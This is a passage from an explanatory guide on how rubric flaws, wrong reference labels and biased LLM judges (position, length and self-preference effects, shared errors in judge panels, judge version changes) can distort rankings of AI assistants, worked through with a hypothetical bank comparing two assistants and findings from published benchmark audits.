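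Whether a judge marks the whole rubric at once may matter less for newer judges. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on nine sets of human-marked texts, and their main conclusions held in both cases. Marking the whole rubric at once cost 18% to 45% less, depending on the judge. This is some reassurance for a team on a budget, but it doesn't show that individual verdicts, or the ranking of two close models, would stay the same.

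### What the wording leaves out

Human markers often share conventions that aren't written in the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three language models marked lower than the human raters on six of the seven sets that used graded levels. In a set of essays by English learners, the raters put 36.3% of the cases in the top two of five levels, while none of the models put more than 4.2% there.

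The raters worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges used the researchers' versions of the rubrics, so unwritten conventions are a plausible explanation. They can't be the full explanation, because another system, Perplexity's Decider, received the same text, and its essay marks agreed with the raters' about as closely as the raters agreed with one another.

A judge that almost never gives a 4 or a 5 will hide differences between good answers. If model A often deserves a 5 where model B deserves a 3, such a judge might give both a 3. A's advantage then disappears from the score, and smaller things such as B's layout can decide which model ranks first.

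A more careful procedure can make scores less sensitive to wording. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a written rubric into a detailed checklist once, then lock it so that the judge sees identical text for every answer. The judge has to cite evidence from the answer, which software checks where possible. The researchers then use 200 human-marked examples to align the results with the human scale. When they reversed the order of the criteria or paraphrased the rubric, agreement with human marks stayed fairly stable, and generally changed less than with methods that relied more directly on the original text. They ran this test only with GPT-4o-mini.

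The procedure also made the scores more accurate. On student essays, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human marks rose from 0.46 to 0.71, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Applying the same final alignment to ordinary scores raised agreement only to 0.54, so most of the gain came from the earlier steps. Removing locking lowered agreement on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07, but each drop was within the margin of error, so it is unclear how much locking contributed by itself.

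Locking the rubric also keeps its flaws. If a criterion's wording favours B, it will do so in every run, and the stable result may look more trustworthy than it is.

### Checks that reveal each fault

The bank can check a sample of its conversations for all of these faults. The team can change the weights or drop a criterion without collecting new verdicts, by recalculating the scores from the stored ones.

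| Possible fault | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | Ask specialists to accept or reject answers without using the rubric | They reject high-scoring answers for reasons that no criterion covers |
| Wrong weights | Recalculate the ranking with other weights that specialists consider reasonable | The order changes |
| Overlapping criteria | Find criteria that nearly always get the same verdict, and drop one | One model loses much more than the other |
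| Verdicts that ignore the criterion | Reverse a criterion so that exactly one version can be true of any answer | Both versions get the same verdict |
| Overall verdicts that ignore the marks | Predict the overall verdict from the criterion marks | The marks explain little of the variation |
| Option-order effects | Mark the sample again with the levels in several random orders | The gap between the models changes |
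| Rubric interference | Mark the sample one criterion at a time and all together | The gap between the models changes |
| Sensitivity to wording | Mark the sample again with paraphrases that specialists consider equivalent | The gap between the models changes |

Like judge bias, paraphrasing the rubric can change the order of the two assistants only if it shifts their scores by different amounts. If a paraphrase lowers A's score by one point and B's by five, B's three-point lead becomes a one-point lead for A. The check doesn't show which wording is right, so specialists would have to mark the answers that the two versions score differently.

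## Checking the reference labels

A judge that follows a sound rubric will still fail a good answer if the reference answer is wrong. An operator's reply at the bank might quote an out-of-date delivery time, or mention something the assistants had no way to look up. Published benchmarks have wrong labels too, and several groups of researchers have corrected them and re-ranked the models. In some of these studies the leading model fell to the middle of the ranking, while in others the order hardly changed.

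### Where wrong labels come from

Some labels are simple mistakes. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two tests of text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. One reference query swapped latitude and longitude. Other errors arose because annotators lacked domain knowledge. They took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, so queries meant to count pupils in those grades also counted kindergarten pupils. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the "doctor's diagnosis", which could come from either of two tables.

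A label can also reflect one person's taste or reading of the question. VQA v2 is a set of questions about pictures. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer is the official one. Guo (*Hard or Mislabeled?*, 2026) sampled 50,000 of the questions and found that for 19% of them, fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer. This disagreement would not have shown up if only one person had answered each question.

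*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traces wrong labels in seven benchmarks mainly to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from earlier datasets, and items with no clear best answer. One wrong label favours an answer claiming that Japanese business etiquette expects women to take the lead in meetings.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, and that each wrong label reverses the verdict, so that a good answer fails and a bad one passes. If the errors have nothing to do with which model is answering or how well, the labels act like a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 1 − e, and the earlier pass-rate equation becomes

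expected score = e + (1 − 2e) × true rate

If a fraction e of the bank's labels are wrong, every gap between models is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, A's 4-point lead becomes 3.2 points, and the bank would need about 1.8 times as many conversations to detect it. The order of the models stays the same for any e below 0.5.

Suppose B's developer trained it on the bank's old operator replies, and B has picked up some of the operators' mistakes. Of the 100 conversations with a wrong reference, A answers 80 well and B answers 40 well. They do equally well on the other 900.

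| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers out of 1,000 | 800 | 760 |
| Score if the label errors are random | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| Score if the label errors match B's mistakes | 74.0% | 78.0% |

The error rate is 10% in both cases, but B wins in the second. In general, B overtakes A when

2e × (A's success rate on the mislabelled items − B's) > true rate of A − true rate of B

With a label error rate e of 0.10 and A truly 4 points better than B, B ranks first only if A's success rate on the mislabelled items is more than 20 points above B's. Here it is 40 points above.

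### Corrections that reshuffled the ranking

In text-to-SQL benchmarks, software runs the model's query and the reference query on the same database and marks the model's query correct if the results match. No language model does the marking, so these benchmarks show the effect of label errors separately from rubric or judge errors.

Jin and Zhu audited two widely used benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. Their AI agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, tested each reference query step by step against the database and wrote a report. Two researchers independently checked every example the agent had flagged, and the whole team of four discussed any disagreements. The team then looked for the same kinds of mistake in other questions about the same databases and added the errors an earlier audit had found in BIRD.

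They found errors in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public answers (62.8%). More than half of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the data, such as overlooking a column that separates schools from school districts. The true rates could be higher, because in the examples that the agent had passed, they looked only for mistakes they had already seen elsewhere. But the counts also include ambiguous questions, where the reference may be one of several reasonable answers.

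To find out whether the errors affected rankings, the researchers drew 100 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set at random and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 reference queries, but they also reworded 19 questions and corrected the background notes for 17. Then they ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both versions. The largest moves were:

| System | Rank with original labels | Rank after correction |
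|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| DTS-SQL | down 6 places | |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. Systems moved five places on average, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32. (Like Kendall's tau, this measure runs from −1 to 1.)

Some of the movement fits the arithmetic above. On two questions, the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT, which tells the database to count each item only once. CHESS included it and failed, while SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators and passed. Correcting the references reversed the results for both systems.

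However, some of the change in ranking came from the clearer questions. When the researchers corrected the reference queries by hand but not the questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.59 with the fully corrected one. They also revised each example up to three times to reach agreement with their o3-based agent. This process may have favoured systems that interpret questions the way o3 does.

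A hundred examples are few for ranking 16 systems. If two systems get different results on 20 of them, sampling error can move the gap between their scores by about nine points either way. With only 16 systems, the correlation of 0.32 is also imprecise and is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.7. But the small sample can't easily explain the whole change in ranking, because with the original labels, the ranking on these 100 examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set. CHESS's gain also looks too large to be luck. The corrections turned 26 of its answers from wrong to right and, given the net gain of 19, seven from right to wrong, which suggests a gain of roughly 8 to 30 points on the full set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that BIRD's errors change the order of the systems, but weak evidence that CHESS is the best one.

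A later audit confirms that errors are common in BIRD and hard to remove. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) had four language models write their own queries and used the disagreements to detect suspect references. They estimate that about 37% of the annotations in BIRD's November 2025 release are wrong, as are about 27% in an older benchmark, Spider. Other estimates for BIRD's development set range from 7% to 50%, depending on the method and on what counts as an error. BIRD's team had reviewed its labels before the November release, with help from five PhD students and industry engineers. Of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues found by hand in a random sample of 200, 47 remained after this review.

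They also calculate that a gap of less than 5.09 points between two systems on BIRD's development set could be due to label errors, so the scores can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20. The calculation assumes that each correction moves the gap by the largest possible amount, in a random direction. This probably overstates the effect of random errors, but it could understate the effect of errors that match one system's tendencies, because those always push the gap in the same direction.

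Much lower label error rates can also change how models rank. POPE tests whether models report objects that aren't in an image, by asking questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel POPE's 500 images by consensus. Of the original labels, 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, compared with 1.7% of the "no" labels. Neuhaus and Hein corrected these and dropped the ambiguous cases, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

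After the correction, InternVL2.5-26B fell from 1st to 10th among 17 models, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to 2nd. The smaller model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the larger one to 44%. Where a "yes" label is wrong, a model that tends to say "yes" gets credit for a wrong answer. The scores were also close, with only 1.4 points between these two models before the correction, so a modest bias was enough to move a model many places.

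### Corrections that barely changed it

ImageNet-Hard is a set of pictures that an earlier image classifier got wrong no matter how they were cropped. About half come from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Guo compared the labels on that half with a careful human relabelling and found that 32% of those pictures had no correct label among the accepted answers.

Correcting the labels changed the rankings of 103 classifiers only a little. On a sample from the whole benchmark, Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90, so about one pair of classifiers in twenty changed order. That figure may overstate how well the original labels rank the classifiers, because two AI judges supplied many of the corrections and missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. But when Guo scored the ImageNet half strictly against the human relabelling,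 tau was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted labels in their benchmark, *BigO(Bench)*, which tests whether models can work out how a program's running time and memory use grow with the size of its input. Measuring software supplies the labels, which agree with human experts 84% of the time for running time and 82% for memory. The researchers aimed to corrupt about 15% of the labels, either by choosing a new label at random or by moving the label one step up or down the scale.

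In five of the six versions of this experiment, all the models' scores fell by nearly the same proportion, and no more than 3 of the 66 pairs of models changed order. In the sixth, where memory labels moved one step down, 9 pairs changed order. Llama 4 Scout already tended to guess one step too low, so the new label errors matched its own errors, and its score rose by 5% while every other model's fell.

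The experiment demonstrates the arithmetic clearly, but the researchers added artificial errors and did not correct the real ones. It therefore wouldn't reveal whether the measuring software's own mistakes favour a particular model.

### Why the results differ

Wrong labels change a ranking more when the models differ in how often they agree with those labels, and when the models' true scores are close together. These factors matter more than the label error rate. ImageNet-Hard has a far higher error rate than POPE, but its ranking changed much less.

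On POPE and BIRD, the models tended to answer in different ways, and the wrong labels favoured some of these tendencies over others. On ImageNet-Hard, a wrong label is one of 1,000 classes, so it probably lowers most classifiers' scores and gives few of them an undeserved mark. The 103 classifiers also range from older networks to models trained on billions of images, so many pairs must be far apart in quality, which helps to keep tau high. The corrections to BIRD changed some of the questions as well as removing label errors.

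Models that have learned from the same faulty data are especially suspect. Land and Bikel studied reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers. On the items they had flagged as mislabelled, one leading reward model agreed with the bad labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would give the model a two-point advantage. The model may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but we can't tell which from its answers alone.

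### How to audit the labels

The bank could start by checking a random sample, the simplest way to estimate how many labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, checking 200 of the 1,000 references will usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of the true rate. A random sample finds few errors for the effort, though, so the bank should also check the references that look suspicious.

Reference labels are worth checking where strong models disagree with them. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models and fitted two curves to each item. In one, a very strong model always matches the label, and in the other it never does. If the second curve fits better, the label is suspect. A GPT-5.4 check that combined several strong models' judgements found that 95% of the 200 most suspect items were mislabelled. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label worked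 nearly as well, at 91.5%.

Guo found a similar pattern in photographs. Of the ImageNet pictures that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11% of ImageNet as a whole. A team that builds a "hard" test set from its models' failures will therefore probably collect mislabelled examples along with the hard ones.

To check whether A beats B, the bank should examine the conversations where their verdicts differ, since these produce the whole gap. It should include both those A won and those B won, or the audit will favour one side. It should also include some that both assistants failed, because the reference may be wrong and one of them right.

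If the bank can't check every reference, it can concentrate on those that affect the score most. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this using wildlife records from Kenya, where labelling a cow as a lion inflates a biodiversity score much more than confusing two common species. The method divides the records into groups, and the number it checks in each is roughly proportional to the group's size times the expected spread of its errors, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a group with error rate p.

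Suppose the bank has 400 conversations about deliveries, where it expects 20% of the references to be wrong, and 600 about balances, where it expects 1%. Multiplying each group's size by the expected standard deviation of its errors gives 160 and about 60, so nearly three-quarters of the checks should go to deliveries. The estimate must then weight each checked item to allow for its chance of selection. With 33,403 wildlife labels, Lin and colleagues typically needed 603 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also lets the auditor stop at any time.

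AI can help find labels that may be wrong, but people should make the decisions. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models pick out doubtful labels in a benchmark on word meanings, and humans set the final ones. On a random sample of BIRD, Zhou and colleagues' system found 91% of the wrong labels, and 81% of those it flagged were wrong, at about three cents per example. Such results don't always carry over to other material. On another set of pictures, ImageNet-A, Guo's two AI judges jointly caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found.

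The checkers need the relevant expertise, so at the bank they should be support specialists with access to the customer's records. Two of them should judge each reference separately, without seeing which assistant it favours. Secretly mixing in a few references with known errors will show how much the checkers miss. Guo's annotator overlooked 4 of 14 such errors.

Even experts will disagree on some cases. The two PhD students who checked labels for Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86% of them, and two professors settled the rest. The bank could send its disputes to a senior specialist, who should be free to decide that a question has no single right answer. The bank can then accept several answers or drop the question, as Neuhaus and Hein did.

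Removing badly written questions can change a ranking. *BenchMarker* (2026) ran ten language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks with and without such questions, and models moved by up to two places, more than when the same number of questions was removed at random. The bank should therefore publish the scores under both the old and the new labels, and keep a copy of each version. If it has reworded any questions, it also has to run both assistants on them again, since the stored answers were given to the old wording.

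## Choosing and testing the judge

Once the bank has a sound rubric and corrected references, it still has to choose a language model as the judge. For a ranking, the most important question is whether the judge's errors differ between the assistants, since the weaker one comes first only if the judge favours it by more than the true gap between them. Teams more often check how well a judge agrees with people and whether it gives the same verdict when rerun on the same answer, but neither check guarantees the right order.

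### Comparing the errors on each model

The bank asks specialists to label a sample of answers from both assistants, without telling them who wrote each answer or how the judge marked it. It then counts the judge's undeserved passes and undeserved fails for each assistant, and subtracts the second from the first to get the judge bias. For the judge that was more lenient towards B, the bank would find roughly this:

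| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved passes | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Undeserved fails | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| Judge bias | −4.0 points | +3.4 points |
| Agreement with specialists | 88% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.68 |

With 300 labelled answers from each assistant, the margin of error on the 7.4-point difference in bias would be about 5 points, small enough to show that the judge favours B. With 100 from each, it would be about 9 points, and the bank could easily miss the problem.

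Cohen's kappa, in the last row, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Specialists accept 80% of A's answers and the judge passes 76%. If both passed answers at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.24, or about 66%, of the answers. They actually agree on 88%, so kappa is 0.65. A judge that passed everything would agree with specialists on 80% of A's answers but have a kappa of 0, so kappa is good at exposing useless judges. But like raw agreement, it doesn't show the direction of the errors, and here it is slightly higher for B, which the judge overrates.

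Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was always far below the raw agreement rate. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts compared in pairs, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But that would give a kappa of 0.78, so chance agreement can't explain the whole gap. Their agreement rate leaves out the pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa probably includes them, and the judges may have handled ties badly.

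A judge's position in a published ranking also does not reliably predict how well it will do on another task. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct rather than which one people prefer. The bank therefore has to test candidate judges on its own support conversations.

### Answer order and length

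Some judges compare two answers side by side, and the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without this position bias would choose each position half of the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. It was also the most consistent judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent too, so a high consistency score does not show that a judge is unbiased.

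The order of the answers tends to matter more when the questions are harder. The median judge changed its verdict after the two answers were swapped on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench.

A team can run every comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgements but stops a preference for one position from helping either model. If each comparison is run in only one order, how often each model appears first can distort the ranking. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that in the MT-Bench data, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b mostly appeared first. The bank's judge avoids this problem because it reads one answer at a time, though the order of criteria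 and options can still affect its scores.

Early studies also warned of verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues found almost none. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relation. They used only one set of instructions, however, and caution against assuming the problem has gone away. Their measure also doesn't account for what people prefer. If longer answers were often better, a judge that ignored length would be underrating them.

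Other tests do find an effect of length. Katoch and colleagues analysed older verdicts by GPT-4 and estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 54% of comparisons between equally good models. Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University instead rewrote answers. Changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's choice in 36.6% of cases, and turning it into a comprehensive list reversed the choice in 39.4%, EconoTimes reported in *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). Norman and colleagues had measured a correlation with length of only 0.003 for GPT-4o.

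The two results are compatible, because length could help an answer on some questions and hurt it on others, leaving almost no correlation overall. Some of the reversals may also have been justified, since a longer or shorter version can be a better answer. The bank could test whether the judge favours length by padding some of A's short replies with sentences that add nothing. If the judge's marks rise and the specialists' don't, the judge has a bias that would help B, which writes longer replies.

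Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the answer order, repeating the marking at least three times and using at least two benchmarks. These precautions are sensible, but none of them compares the judge's errors on different models.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim tested how much rankings depend on the choice of judge. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the main results. They used 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, each with one user's vote, covering nine systems in 33 pairings. Five judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

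The votes showed a statistically significant winner in 23 of the 33 pairings. The last column below shows in how many of those 23 the judge also found a significant winner, and how often that winner was the voters' choice.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking | Winners that matched the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
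| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The best judges recovered the voters' ranking well despite a kappa of only about 0.3, because one person's vote is noisy and the noise averages out over about a hundred battles. Twenty-five verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite reliably identified the voters' favourite in 22 of the 23 pairings, whereas eight pairings needed at least 50 human votes. Luna's verdicts did not reliably identify the favourite in 16 pairings, even with the largest samples tested.

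The cheap Haiku and Flash-Lite models matched the voters better than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. The votes record what users liked, so a closer match doesn't make a judge more accurate. The larger models may have given more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the study didn't test this. Luna may also be a better judge than it appears here, because it ran with its reasoning turned off. Nine systems are too few for precise values of tau. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as a logistical reason. But the difference between Luna and the best judges is so large that these limits hardly affect the main finding, which is that one judge nearly reproduced the voters' ranking while another, given the same answers, produced a ranking that bore little relation to it.

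### Favouritism towards a model family

Judges may favour their own answers or those of models from the same company. In a study by Arena (2026), which runs Chatbot Arena, twelve language models judged 1,460 battles from 2026. The models preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. At that rate, if voters chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time. Most of the models favoured both their own responses and those of other models from the same company, as Han and Kim describe.

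In Han and Kim's own results, judges did not consistently favour their makers' systems. They measured how much higher or lower each judge scored a company's systems than the voters did, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Opus scored the systems of Anthropic, its maker, 10 points higher than the voters did, and Flash-Lite scored Google's 16 points higher. But Haiku, also from Anthropic, scored Anthropic's systems 10 points lower. Luna, from OpenAI, scored OpenAI's systems 7 points lower and Anthropic's 25 points higher. A judge may therefore favour some systems even if its maker has no model in the comparison.

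Some of these differences may come from less noise in the judges' verdicts rather than favouritism. The voters put systems from Google and OpenAI in the top four places and Anthropic's three systems in the last three. A judge with the same preferences as the voters but less noisy verdicts would give the top systems even more wins, and so appear to favour their makers. This could explain why Flash-Lite and Haiku both leaned towards Google and OpenAI and away from Anthropic. It can't explain why Opus ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth when the voters ranked it seventh.

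Flash-Lite favoured Google heavily but still matched the voters' ranking, because its bias widened existing gaps. An equally strong bias towards a weaker system could put that system first. A judge that has ranked one set of models correctly therefore needs another test when new models are added to the dashboard.

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right, so researchers have to separate favouritism from quality to measure it. *Play Favorites* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers, adjusting for how human experts rated the quality of each. The researchers applied the method to nine judges and more than 5,000 answers.

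Katoch and colleagues try to remove favouritism from a ranking with a statistical model:

chance that A beats B = σ(ability of A − ability of B + position effect + affinity for A − affinity for B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and "affinity" is the judge's preference for a particular model. The statistical model also includes a term for length. Fitting it to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench gave an affinity of 0.411 for models from GPT-4's own family, which means a family member would win about 60% of comparisons against an equally good outsider. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a tau of 0.80, so about one pair of models in ten changed order.

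Katoch and colleagues give no margin of error for this estimate, and they didn't compare the corrected MT-Bench ranking with human preferences. Their correction also raised the ability estimates of models from the judge's own provider, although removing favouritism should by itself lower them. Their estimate of position bias is uncertain too, since its 95% interval includes zero. The equation usefully describes how favouritism can enter a ranking, but this experiment doesn't show that fitting it produces a better ranking.

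A judge can also favour another company's model if that model was trained on the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) found that judges favour "student" models trained on data from a model related to the judge. If B's developer used the judge or a related model to write training examples, B may have picked up the style the judge prefers. The bank should ask both vendors which models generated their training data, although they may not know or want to say. Comparing the judge's errors on A and B would reveal the bias whatever its source.

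### Panels of judges

Using several judges can reduce the influence of any one of them. *CyclicJudge* tested five models that both answered questions and judged the answers. On MT-Bench, the GPT-5.2 judge ranked GPT-5.2 first, the Llama judge ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, and the Gemini and Claude judges ranked Gemini 3 Flash first. The Qwen judge had Gemini and Qwen tied for first, although Qwen came last on the panel's average. The Qwen judge gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10, so it may have been unable to tell good answers from mediocre ones, rather than favouring its own.

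The paper's remedy is to have the judges take turns. With five judges, the bank would have each one mark both assistants' answers in 200 of the 1,000 conversations, so the total number of marks would be the same as with one judge. If one judge favoured B by 10 points and the other four favoured neither assistant, B's advantage would be only 2 points.

The researchers compared this method with others that used the same number of judge calls, and counted how often each ranked a different model first than the full panel did. This happened 51% of the time with one judge chosen at random for the whole test, 33% with a random judge for each answer, 27% with all five judges marking fewer answers, and 20% when the judges took turns. The test treated the panel's average as the correct ranking, so the method can estimate the panel's ranking with fewer judge calls, but it can't remove a bias that all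 five judges share.

Judges do share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. If the judges' errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong together. In one dataset this happened on 51 of 1,000 questions. Kohli calculates how many independent judges the panel is worth:

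effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on this dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or combining them in other established ways, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would achieve. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so the panel might do better on clearer cases. However, a smaller check on pairs of chatbot answers also gave only about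 two effective votes.

Panels can still be useful despite this evidence, mainly because they protect a team against choosing a bad judge. As Kohli notes, earlier research supporting panels compared them with the average judge, and a team without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of five judges did worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite but better than Opus, Sonnet or Luna.

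Han and Kim also tested the common check of repeating a comparison with a judge from another company and trusting the result only if both judges agree. They used the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, 80% of the significant winners found by a single judge matched the voters' choice, compared with 90% of those on which two judges agreed. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were right on the same 22 pairings and wrong on the same one, so combining them achieved nothing. When either was paired with Luna, seven of the eight shared conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairings were left without a conclusion. When two judges agree, a team can't tell whether the second judge is filtering out mistakes or just repeating the first judge's results.

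In battles where none of the three judges gave a tie, all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Shared bias could explain the gap, but so could noisy votes, because each battle has only one vote. If 15% of voters clicked on the worse answer, three perfect judges would all disagree with the vote in 15% of battles. Han and Kim can't separate this noise from shared bias, though they found two signs that noise matters. Joint disagreements were less common when voters had a clearer preference between the systems, and the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairings. Noisy votes could also have affected Arena's finding, which Han and Kim cite, that voters agreed with a unanimous verdict from twelve judges only 60.6% of the time. Kohli's evidence of shared errors is stronger because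 each question had 100 human labels.

Better statistics may recover some of the accuracy lost when judges share errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats the judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and other influences that several judges share, such as a liking for long answers. It estimates these parts separately by looking at which judges' scores rise and fall together. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. It needs no human labels, but one version assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the scores. If every judge is more impressed by B's layout than by its accuracy, that version could mistake layout for quality. The researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

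A team with very many human verdicts could train its own judge. Arena reports that a model trained on millions of its votes predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The bank has far too few specialist labels for this. It would do better to use its labels to compare several existing judges and keep the one whose errors on A and B are most alike.

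### When the judge model changes

A dashboard may also plot a model's scores over time, and a new version of the judge can change those scores even if the model stays the same. Suppose A's true pass rate falls from 80% in March to 76% in June, and the bank switches to a newer version of its judge between the two tests. On A's answers, the old version has a sensitivity of 0.90 and the new one 0.97. Both have a specificity of 0.80.

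| A's answers | True rate | Old judge's score | New judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 76.0% | 81.6% |
| June | 76% | 73.2% | 78.5% |

The dashboard shows 76.0% for March and 78.5% for June, so A seems to have improved by 2.5 points, although it has got 4 points worse. If the bank kept the March answers, it can mark them again with the new judge. The March score then rises from 76.0% to 81.6%, and because the answers are identical, the rise comes from the judge. Under the new judge, A's score falls by about 3 points from March to June. If the two versions of the judge disagree on 10% of the marks, re-marking 1,000 answers will measure the shift to within about two points.

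Changing the judge can change scores a lot. In the *CyclicJudge* experiment, one judge gave Llama's answers an average of 8.7 out of 10, and another gave the same answers 6.9. When the judge is updated, the bank should re-mark old answers from both assistants, because the update could raise B's score by more than A's and change which one is ahead.

The choice of fixed answers also matters. Norman and colleagues ran three generations of OpenAI models as judges on the same items. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 with GPT-4o to 0.49 with GPT-4.1 and 0.61 with GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, kappa was 0.45 or 0.46 for all three, so a team using only MT-Bench would have seen almost no difference between them. The fixed set should therefore include difficult cases, such as polished replies with one false promise.

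These were openly different models, but providers can also change a model without changing its name. Norman and colleagues mention this risk but couldn't measure it, because they collected all their data within five weeks. The bank should choose a dated version of the judge if the provider offers one, and re-mark the fixed set regularly even if the provider hasn't announced an update. It also needs to know how much the marks vary when nothing has changed. When Han and Kim judged the same battles three times, Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times for every battle, but Luna did so for only 81%.

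Re-marking shows whether the judge has changed but not whether it has improved, so specialists need to label some of the fixed answers. The bank should also add recent answers to the set from time to time, because a new judge might mark the March answers as the old one did but score answers in a new assistant's style differently.

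## Adding up the errors from rubric, labels and judge

A rubric, a set of reference labels and a judge can each favour B by too little to change the ranking, and still put B first together. Suppose A is truly 4 points better, and each of the three stages moves the final scores by 1.5 points in B's favour:

| Stages that favour B | Result on the dashboard |
|---|---|
| None | A leads by 4 points |
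| Any one | A leads by 2.5 points |
| Any two | A leads by 1 point |
| All three | B leads by 0.5 points |

If the bank tested each stage separately, it would find that none of them could reverse the order on its own, and it might approve all three. Whether the order reverses depends on the total bias, so the bank has to test the whole pipeline as well as its parts.

### Aligned and independent errors

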